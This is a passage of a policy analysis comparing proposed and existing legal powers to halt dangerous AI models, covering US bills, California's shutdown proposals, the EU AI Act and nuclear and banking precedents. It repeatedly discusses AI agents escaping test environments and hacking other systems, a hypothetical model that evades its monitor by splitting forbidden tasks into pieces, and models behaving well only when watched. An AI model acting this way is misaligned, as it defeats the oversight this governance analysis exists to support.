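| Court | D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order |
| Expiry | None | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable |
| Penalty for defiance | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to ten years in prison if willful |

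Every FRONTIER order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that could remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets the criteria or once lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk, whichever comes first. The company can apply to have the order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. To renew a final order, the Secretary must make a new finding based on the facts at that time.

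The two bills also treat official delay in opposite ways. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company stays shut down if the Secretary ignores a petition. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the company asks for a hearing and Commerce has not ruled by the 45th day, the provisional order lapses. Commerce then cannot issue a final order, which requires a provisional order still in force, or a second provisional order on the same facts. This protects companies well, but a scheduling failure could end the halt on a dangerous model.

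Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the weights and any later model that the company trains largely on the old model's outputs. A developer therefore could not avoid the order by restarting from a slightly altered checkpoint. The order would also bind the company's affiliates and successors.

FRONTIER gives Commerce a narrow conditional-restart mandate. Commerce can let a model run on the condition that it has specified safeguards, which in practice means ordering repairs to the model or its security. It cannot use section 8 to replace executives who ignored warnings.

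The bill's biggest procedural weakness is that no court may review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. The June order lasted 18 days. Under this bill, an identical order could begin and end without any judge reviewing it, although Anthropic would have received reasons, written criteria for lifting the order, and the right to a hearing.

The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This may not prevent a repeat of the June action, because it depends on the reason the official gives. In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A later Secretary could cite the same danger and argue that section 8 did not apply, and a court would have to decide what the real reason was.

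Others think the threshold is too high. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that the provisions with real force apply only to catastrophic risks, and that the drafters probably set the thresholds as low as they thought politically possible. The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard such a threshold could be to meet. FRONTIER's emergency power has no exclusion for testing, so OpenAI would not have been protected by the fact that the break-in happened during a test. But Commerce would have had to find that something far worse was imminent. A model that has just escaped and hacked a company is decent evidence of that, but hardly proof.

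The same essay points out that a developer can make escapes stop by removing a model's tendency to escape, or by accidentally teaching it to escape only when nobody is watching, and that incident reports would look the same in both cases. This matters even more for ending a halt. If Commerce's only criterion for lifting an order were a month without escapes, a sufficiently deceptive model could meet it.

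Commerce would have help finding dangers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside auditors with continuing access to their records. An auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge decide whether to suspend a model. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays its main provisions from a Politico report of October 16. The Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington for a suspension but could not order one itself. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through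 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule because it lost its best products after an unexplained letter, but the idea predates the letter. Days earlier, in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* on June 10, two days before the order. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft bill represents that framework's proposals.

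The framework listed options for enforcement. A government agency could act if a developer skipped a required safety report or evaluation, hired an unqualified or biased evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. One optional safeguard was to require the agency to go to court to use any of these powers. But for imminent dangers, the framework suggested that the agency might act first, with the measure reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it.

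The reported draft leaves out that emergency step. According to Business Today, Commerce would have to go to a judge even after deciding that the danger was imminent. The reported list of dangers is also shorter. It omits a category the framework covered, AI systems that automate research and development in ways that could speed up or worsen the other risks.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Its most important weakness in an emergency is probably that it requires a judge. The delay need not be long, since judges can issue temporary orders within hours. It would be harder to assemble technical evidence that persuades a judge with no engineers on staff while the model is still running. However, the developer would find it much harder to dismiss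 a judge's order as a political favor to a rival.

The draft may also leave a gap around training. Reuters describes the government's power as covering a model's release or use, while the ban on action by everyone else also covers development. If both descriptions are exact, no federal official could stop a dangerous training run, although a judge with power to suspend "a model" might read that power broadly enough to include training. Reuters mentions no maximum length for a suspension and no rule for renewing one. If the draft sets neither, the judge would decide both, and either side could presumably return to court if the facts changed.

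The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, including California's. In June, Anthropic opposed overriding such laws unless Congress passed a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. A bill without the act-first power arguably fails that standard. Anthropic could answer that it always presented the enforcement options as ones lawmakers could choose from and combine. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early, private draft, so these terms may change.

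Amodei has since moved toward earlier intervention. On November 30 he published an outline that would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the outline would place evaluators inside companies and might impose a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. This halt would begin automatically and end on a known date, without anyone having to prove an emergency.

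Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced bills that would do so and would stop training directly. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would pause all work on systems above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The pause would end when the government was ready, regardless of whether any model was safe. Congress could prolong it by withholding the department's budget.

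### Prospects in Congress

The SAFE AI Act is the least developed of the four. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released its outline on November 19. Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", with civil penalties for violations of the act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. If the final bill keeps the phrase "a serious and immediate danger" without numerical thresholds, officials could act against smaller dangers than FRONTIER allows, and courts would have a less definite standard for reviewing their decisions.

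As of November 26, the AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on January 3. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will then hold the fourth-ranking Democratic post in the House, chair of the party's caucus.

Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, but her revision would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

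The Senate has not agreed on a text. In September, negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, and giving federal courts a role when the government wants to block a model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

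Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto, and in September President Trump said that existing powers were adequate. A halt law he opposed would therefore need substantial Republican support.

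## California's proposed emergency shutdown power

California may pass a shutdown law before Congress does. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report recommending that state officials be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. The recommendations are not binding, and the state has no such power today, as UA.News reported in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

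The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report. It consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives companies' AI incident reports. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the experts. Jason Goldman and Alondra Nelson held technology and science posts in the White House. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University works on legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Rob Reich of Stanford University studies the governance of new technology.

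### From SB 1047 to the September order

Newsom rejected a weaker version of this idea two years earlier. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have required a developer, before training a large model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The bill created no official who could order a shutdown.

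Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, that the bill did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He then set up a working group. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of the bill, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The group reported in June 2025 that AI could cause "potentially irreversible harms" and recommended evaluation by independent outsiders.

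SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but it left out the shutdown duty. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as a compromise that required transparency instead of imposing regulatory control.

Newsom changed his position after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked other organizations' systems. On September 18, 2026, he ordered the two state agencies to recommend, within two months, how the law could require a kill switch, place outside evaluators in AI companies and widen incident reporting to cover loss of control. The order did not require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch"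 creation*. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy thought SB 1047 had been more specific because it required safeguards before training started, according to UA.News' *Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*. The November recommendations go further than SB 1047 in at least one respect, because they would let the state itself order a shutdown.

### What an order would require

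Officials would need compelling evidence of either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. Current state law sets a high threshold for catastrophe, a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The loss-of-control ground could cover the Hugging Face break-in more easily than either House bill does.

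Under the proposal, the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger itself, as Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. OpenAI's own pause last summer might therefore have kept the state out. Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5 on the afternoon of June 12 would have met the "would not" condition, but the jailbreak behind that dispute was poor evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

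Companies would also have to prepare for an order. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes containment protocols that developers would draw up with their cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. The proposal therefore explicitly covers training, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act. Independent technical bodies would test the protocols regularly, partly to make sure a model cannot resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The agency concedes that models already running on outside servers would be difficult to disable.

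An order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the company could ask for a temporary injunction. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require the government to persuade a judge first, and the FRONTIER Act would delay most court review until a final order. California's approach seems better than either for a real emergency, because the model stays off during the court case and the case can start within days. A judge at that stage will have little time and incomplete evidence, so a lot will depend on how the legislature words the limits on the order.

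### The least restrictive measure

The state must use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. If a model in public use were attacking other companies' servers, officials might only need to cut its access to the internet, and customers could keep using it to edit documents.

This rule is harder to apply when nobody understands the problem yet. In the invented case of the model that evades its monitor, officials could stop the run and the internal use on the first day, but would not yet know whether the company's older models were affected. An order that leaves the older models running may be too narrow to remove the threat, but if it includes them, the company can argue that it is too broad. A workable law would let officials start with a broad order, based on what they know that day, and require them to narrow it as they learn more.

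The rule also limits how far the state can intervene in the company. Removing a chief executive could almost never be the least restrictive way to deal with an imminent danger, because switching off the model is quicker and changes less. It is less clear whether officials could order repairs. They could let a model keep running if the developer adds a new filter, since that is milder than a shutdown. Once the model is off, though, the company can argue that the threat has gone and that the rule doesn't allow officials to demand a filter as well.

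### When has an imminent danger passed?

The state must also rescind an order once the imminent danger has passed, which may happen almost immediately if the order works.

Suppose that, in the invented case, the state issues its order on a Monday. By evening the chips have stopped and the employees have lost access to the checkpoint. The model can't do anything, so it is not an imminent danger. On Tuesday the company's lawyers ask the state to rescind the order, and on a literal reading of the proposal it must. On Wednesday the company restarts the run from the same checkpoint, with the same broken monitor and the same training tasks, and the model goes back to hiding its work. The state could issue a second order, but it would have to rescind that one for the same reason.

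Officials would reply that the danger had gone only because of their order, and a sensible judge would probably agree. American courts normally continue with a case when a defendant stops the conduct after being sued but could easily start again. Still, it would be safer to write this into the law than to rely on a judge who has two days to decide.

The table compares four possible wordings. It assumes that the company needs six weeks to rebuild the monitor and fix the training tasks, and that outside testing takes another two.

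| The order ends once... | When it would end in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| the imminent danger has passed, read literally | Monday evening | The company has repaired nothing. |
| lifting the order would not create an imminent danger | Perhaps within days, if the company agrees to restart from a first-week checkpoint | The same tasks may teach the model to evade again a few weeks later. |
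| the developer shows that resuming would not recreate the danger | After about eight weeks | Someone has to predict how the model will behave, and a cautious official can keep saying no. |
| the developer has found and repaired the cause | Nobody knows | The halt could last for years if the cause stays unexplained. |

The FRONTIER Act contains something close to the second wording, which improves on the literal reading because it covers what would happen after a restart. But the word "imminent" is still a problem, because a model that will probably become dangerous in three weeks is arguably not an imminent danger today.

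The third wording is probably the best of the four. It would prevent the restart on Wednesday without requiring a complete explanation of the model's behavior, which might be impossible to get. However, the halt would last eight weeks instead of one day. The order would also need an exception for safety research. Test results from a model that evades monitoring would still be unreliable evidence.

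This wording would also change the kind of mandate the state has. If officials can refuse a restart until the monitor works, they have a conditional-restart mandate, even if the law calls it an emergency shutdown power. The legislature should decide deliberately whether to grant that mandate. Commerce obtained repairs from Anthropic in June even though Congress had made no such decision.

After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance. This should help with later incidents but may do little about the current one. The order would end when the danger passes, whether or not the investigators have finished, so a model could be back in use before anyone knows what caused the incident. The legislature could require at least a preliminary finding before a restart, though the company would then have to wait for the state's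 investigators.

There is a decent argument for leaving the rescission rule as it is. An emergency power should be brief, and the state can require repairs through its ordinary rules, with more time and better evidence. This works only if the ordinary rules are in place when the emergency order ends. If the legislature passes only the shutdown power, the company in the example can restart its unrepaired model on Wednesday.

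### Standards, verifiers and a cap on self-improvement

The Government Operations Agency also proposed ordinary rules to go with the emergency power. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, which large developers would have to meet throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed companies or nonprofits, called independent verification organizations, would turn the standards into tests, keep assessing the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

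Newsom signed two laws in September that provide a starting point. SB 813 creates a framework for the verification organizations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry for AI auditors. The hard part will be keeping the verifiers independent of the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers. To protect that independence, the agency proposes to let the state revoke a verifier's license and to consider having officials, rather than developers, choose each company's verifier, according to CalMatters.

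In the invented case, a verifier could test the monitor before the restart and find that splitting a forbidden task into small pieces still defeats it. If the standards required a working monitor, the company would have to fix it regardless of when the emergency order ended. A verifier might also have found the flaw before the model did. These powers match the repair and supervision steps on the ladder of powers, and they would apply without an emergency.

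Other recommendations would help the state learn about problems sooner. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days. Al Bayan also gives a 24-hour limit for an imminent catastrophic risk, which SB 53 already requires. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. An engineer who resigned because executives had ignored warnings about the monitor could then report this to the state with less fear of retaliation.

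The most unusual proposal is a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit that work if it created a material risk of catastrophe. The state could therefore act before the danger was imminent. In the invented case, the state might stop the company from using the evasive model to help build its successor, even after the model had returned to other work.

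The agency did not recommend imposing the cap immediately. Campaigners quoted that line with disapproval in AI Special Session's *Newsom*, arguing that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late to act. Their concern about speed is reasonable, but the state doesn't yet know how much AI research the companies have automated, so it would have to guess where to set the cap. Requiring the companies to disclose that figure first, with a short deadline, would avoid the guess without delaying the decision for long.

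Together these powers could reform much of what a developer does, including how it tests models, secures them and uses them internally. They would not replace the company's leaders or split it up. The invented company's executives could keep their jobs even if they had ignored every warning, as long as the company met the standards afterwards.

### The legislature so far

The legislature has not passed any of the November recommendations. Lawmakers questioned AI executives and experts at a committee hearing in October (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*), but all pending bills died when the two-year session ended on November 30. The new legislature meets on December 7 for about two hours, then goes into recess until January 4, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office.

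On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. He was "ready to go" with a special session but needed legislative leaders to agree, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, told CapRadio he thought a session before January was unlikely, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

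On December 1 Newsom announced a substitute, an executive order planned for the following week that would let state agencies begin preparing for laws he expects to pass within months. He said four lawmakers, whom he did not name, have drafted bills based on the report. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) identifies two senators with related proposals: Josh Becker, who wants to pace AI development, and Jerry McNerney, who wants safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Federal law may leave room for these state proposals, since the three main bills in Congress would no longer override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

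As Wolffe describes them, the two senators' proposals cover the ordinary rules but not the emergency power. Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on both, by putting standards, independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law.

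## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Union already has a law like the ones Congress and California are debating. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can tell a developer to take a model off the European market. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer that refuses.

These powers cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their developers must address dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's AI Office enforces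 the rules.

Just before enforcement began, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments dated July 8, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. It did not change Articles 90 to 93, which set out the Commission's powers over models step by step. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

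### From an alert to an evaluation

Under Article 90, the process starts with a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that 60 experts have been appointed to the panel. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of all members must support the alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to act or close the alert, starting once the panel has answered any questions.

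The Commission can act without an alert, whether on its own initiative, on a complaint from a company that builds on the model, or on a tip sent through its whistleblower tool. In an emergency it would probably do so, because collecting the 31 votes needed for an alert takes time.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act. It must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives.

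*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows the European Commission to demand that evaluators get access to the model's weights, its source code and the servers that host it, with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for the developer to learn what the evaluators are looking for and train the next version to pass.

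### The three kinds of measure

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure, all of which must be "necessary and appropriate". Only the second kind the article lists depends on an evaluation.

| Measure | Finding required | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54 | The developer has not met duties on documentation, copyright, a summary of training data, or appointing a representative in the EU | Publish a missing summary of the training data |
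| Reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level | Repair a filter that a jailbreak defeats |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None specified | Stop offering the model in Europe |

Article 93 sets the loosest test for the harshest measure. Commission officials call this measure a last resort, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes it as the most extreme case, but Article 93 itself contains no such limit. The general EU principle of proportionality would still apply, so a court would probably want a good explanation of why a milder measure was not enough.

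The first measure also does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. If a developer's safety work is poor, the Commission can fine the developer for breaking the Act, but it would normally have to complete an evaluation before demanding specific fixes.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the finished products built on models. Withdrawing a system prevents further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from users or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, the Commission could make a developer switch off a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not copies that others have downloaded.

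Before requesting a measure, the Commission must give its exact reasons and allow the developer at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, and unlike the FRONTIER Act, Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction, no test for lifting it and no duty to review it. A developer that had repaired its model could ask the Commission to lift the restriction, and could perhaps sue if the Commission refused.

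### Fines and urgent orders

Under Article 93, the Commission only "requests" these measures, but it can fine a developer that ignores a request up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a developer that breaks the Act, ignores a request for information or refuses access for an evaluation. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

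For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. A company might pay that if withdrawing its best model would cost more. Article 101, which covers these fines, mentions periodic penalties in passing but does not clearly authorize them.

The Digital Omnibus partly fills this gap. When one company makes both a model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can now order corrective action on the system. If the company doesn't comply, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the same developer. The Commission therefore has stronger powers over these systems than over the models they are built on.

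The European Commission's July regulation adds a faster power for emergencies. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. To do so, it must have evidence that at first sight shows an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. It could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had obeyed every rule.

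This power may not survive a court challenge. The Commission created it in a regulation meant to settle the details of evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue that only the EU's lawmakers can authorize a ban. The regulation also sets no maximum length for interim measures, whereas EU competition law requires them to run for a specified period, which the Commission can renew if necessary.

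### Closing a case through commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The case then closes without a fine or a finding that the developer did anything wrong.

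In the invented case of the model that evades its monitor, suppose the developer has already released the model in Europe. The developer might commit to rebuilding the monitor, retraining the model from a checkpoint that predates the evasion, and reporting any new evasion to the AI Office. If the Commission accepted these commitments, the case could close on the day of the decision, before the developer had done any of the work. The commitments would remain binding, and Article 93 sets no end date for them.

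The Act does not say clearly what happens if the developer breaks its commitments. Article 93 contains no rule on reopening the case, and Article 101 does not list a broken commitment among the grounds for a fine. The Commission could argue that the breach infringes the Act or amounts to ignoring a requested measure, but the developer could reasonably reply that it offered the commitments before the Commission requested anything.

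The July regulation supplies part of the answer. It lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings if:

- the developer breaks its binding commitments;
- the measures the Commission requested do not work;
- the decision to close relied on incomplete or misleading information; or
- the systemic risk from the model changes significantly.

The last ground is useful because a retrained model could learn a new way to evade its monitor even if the developer kept every promise. But reopening a case only lets the Commission begin again. It does not restore an earlier restriction on the model or punish a breach.

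The new rules for AI systems are clearer than those for models. The amended text from Osborne Clarke lets the AI Office reopen a case when a company breaks its commitments, fine it for the breach and add daily penalties until it complies. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on systems. Articles 90 to 94 don't require this for models, so the public might never learn what a developer had promised. Lawmakers could fix most of these problems by applying the same rules to models.

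### Models in training or internal use

The Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. In the original version of the invented case, the model is still in training, so the Commission could not stop the run even if it knew about the evasion.

The three hundred employees' use of an earlier checkpoint is a harder case. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out an argument that the Act may cover it. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies it for its "own use in the Union". According to the Act's preamble, a developer that builds its model into such a system has also placed the model on the market. If some of the employees worked in Paris and used the checkpoint through a coding agent, the model could fall under the Act.

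But the same part of the preamble exempts "purely internal processes" from the duties if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The developer would say this describes its coding agent. The Commission could reply that the agent's code goes into products the developer sells. Pistillo considers the question open. If everyone who used the checkpoint worked in California, the Commission would have an even weaker case and would have to show that the output reached the EU, for example as code sent to colleagues in Paris.

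A separate exemption covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets it using a distinction from EU chemicals law between small experiments under controlled conditions and research aimed at a product. This reading would exempt a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that helps engineers build the next commercial model.

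Even if the Act covers the checkpoint, the power to restrict or recall a model is designed for models on the market. To end the checkpoint's use inside the company, the Commission might have to evaluate it and then request its removal to reduce a risk. That could take longer than the rest of the training run.

The Commission has more influence over training after the model goes on sale. Developers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development, so the Commission could later ask what the company did when its engineer discovered the evasion. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to continue development only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable, and the AI Office monitors whether they follow the code.

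The test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been exempt too. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that the test became real-world testing when the agents escaped. However, lawmakers wrote the real-world exception for deliberate trials. The Commission would have a stronger case with any model involved that OpenAI was already offering in Europe.

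### The first use of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models, which the Commission did not name, and asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

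etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, links the requests to the escapes of AI agents from test environments. On September 11, a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", as quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

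The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself. It told reporters that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI but would not say which versions of their models were available in the EU. Its powers depend heavily on which versions are available there.

### Changing the company

None of the measures in Article 93 mentions a developer's management, structure or ownership. By contrast, Regulation 1/2003, which governs how the Commission enforces EU competition rules against cartels and abuse of market power, allows structural remedies such as the forced sale of a business.

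A structural remedy must be proportionate to the infringement and necessary to end it. The Commission can impose one only if no change in the company's behavior would be equally effective, or if an equally effective change would burden the company more. According to the regulation's preamble, changing a structure that existed before the infringement is proportionate only when the structure itself creates a substantial risk that the infringement will continue or happen again. This test resembles California's proposed rule on the least restrictive measure, but it allows a breakup.

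Suppose the hypothetical developer ignored three warnings about its monitor because the safety team reported to the head of sales. Under a test like this, the Commission would first have to consider whether the team could report to someone else instead. If the company had already tried that and the sales department had still overruled the team, the case for separating the two businesses would be much stronger.

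The AI Act has no equivalent. The Commission could try to treat reorganization as a way of reducing risk, and a court might uphold a request for an independent safety team. It probably would not uphold a request to sell a division or dismiss an executive, because lawmakers expressly granted structural powers in competition law and left them out of the AI Act. The Commission can use competition law against an AI developer only if the developer breaks competition rules, and training a dangerous model does not break them.

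A developer could still offer to reorganize as part of its commitments. It might well do so if it were about to lose the European market, just as Anthropic accepted lasting supervision in June to get its models back online.

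## A reactor and a bank that had to reform before restrictions were lifted

In nuclear power and banking, American regulators have made companies change how they were run before lifting a restriction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio closed for two years, until its operator had repaired the reactor and reformed the management that let it corrode. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stopped Wells Fargo from growing for more than seven years but let it continue its existing business. Neither regulator took control of the company.

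### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse keeps its nuclear fuel in a steel vessel filled with hot water under high pressure. Control rods, which regulate the reaction, pass through nozzles in the vessel's lid, called the head. The water contains boric acid, which can corrode the steel if it leaks.

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran the plant, shut the reactor down on February 16, 2002, to refuel it and check the nozzles for cracks like those found in similar reactors. On March 6 its employees found a cavity in the head. According to the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), water had leaked unnoticed from small cracks in one nozzle for a long time. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC rated the company's failures "red", the most serious of its four color ratings.

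The reactor was already off, so the NRC only had to keep it off. A week after the discovery, the NRC sent FENOC a letter recording six commitments by the company. These included getting the NRC's approval before restarting, finding the cause of the damage, checking the rest of the cooling system, and keeping any parts of the old head that investigators might need.

### The restart checklist

In April 2002 the NRC put the plant under Manual Chapter 0350, its procedure for reactors shut down for a long time because of serious performance problems. A special panel of NRC officials took over from the routine inspection program. The NRC had based the procedure on its experience with earlier restarts, so the panel did not have to invent one during the crisis.

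In August the panel issued a checklist of everything FENOC had to resolve before the NRC would consider a restart. The checklist drew on NRC inspections and FENOC's own recovery plan, so the company influenced its exit conditions, but the panel had the final say. The checklist eventually had about 30 items. The table gives some examples, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to judge.

| What FENOC had to show | What the NRC accepted |
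|---|---|
| The replacement head was sound | FENOC used a head built for a canceled plant in Michigan. It met the engineering code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and did not leak at normal operating pressure and temperature. |
| Debris would not disable the emergency pumps | FENOC modified the pumps and tested the design on a mock-up. |
| The operators were ready | Inspectors watched them around the clock and saw no significant problems. |
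| The program for finding and fixing faults worked | Inspectors still found deficiencies but thought the program good enough for a restart. FENOC promised further improvements. |
| The management reforms worked | Inspectors examined them in three phases and then did a follow-up. |

The panel revised the checklist in October 2002 and in January and July 2003 in response to what it learned at the plant. A company in this position can fairly worry that the regulator will keep adding conditions. But a list fixed in August 2002 would have left out any problem not yet found, and the long shutdown revealed other faults, including several that had affected safety systems in the past.

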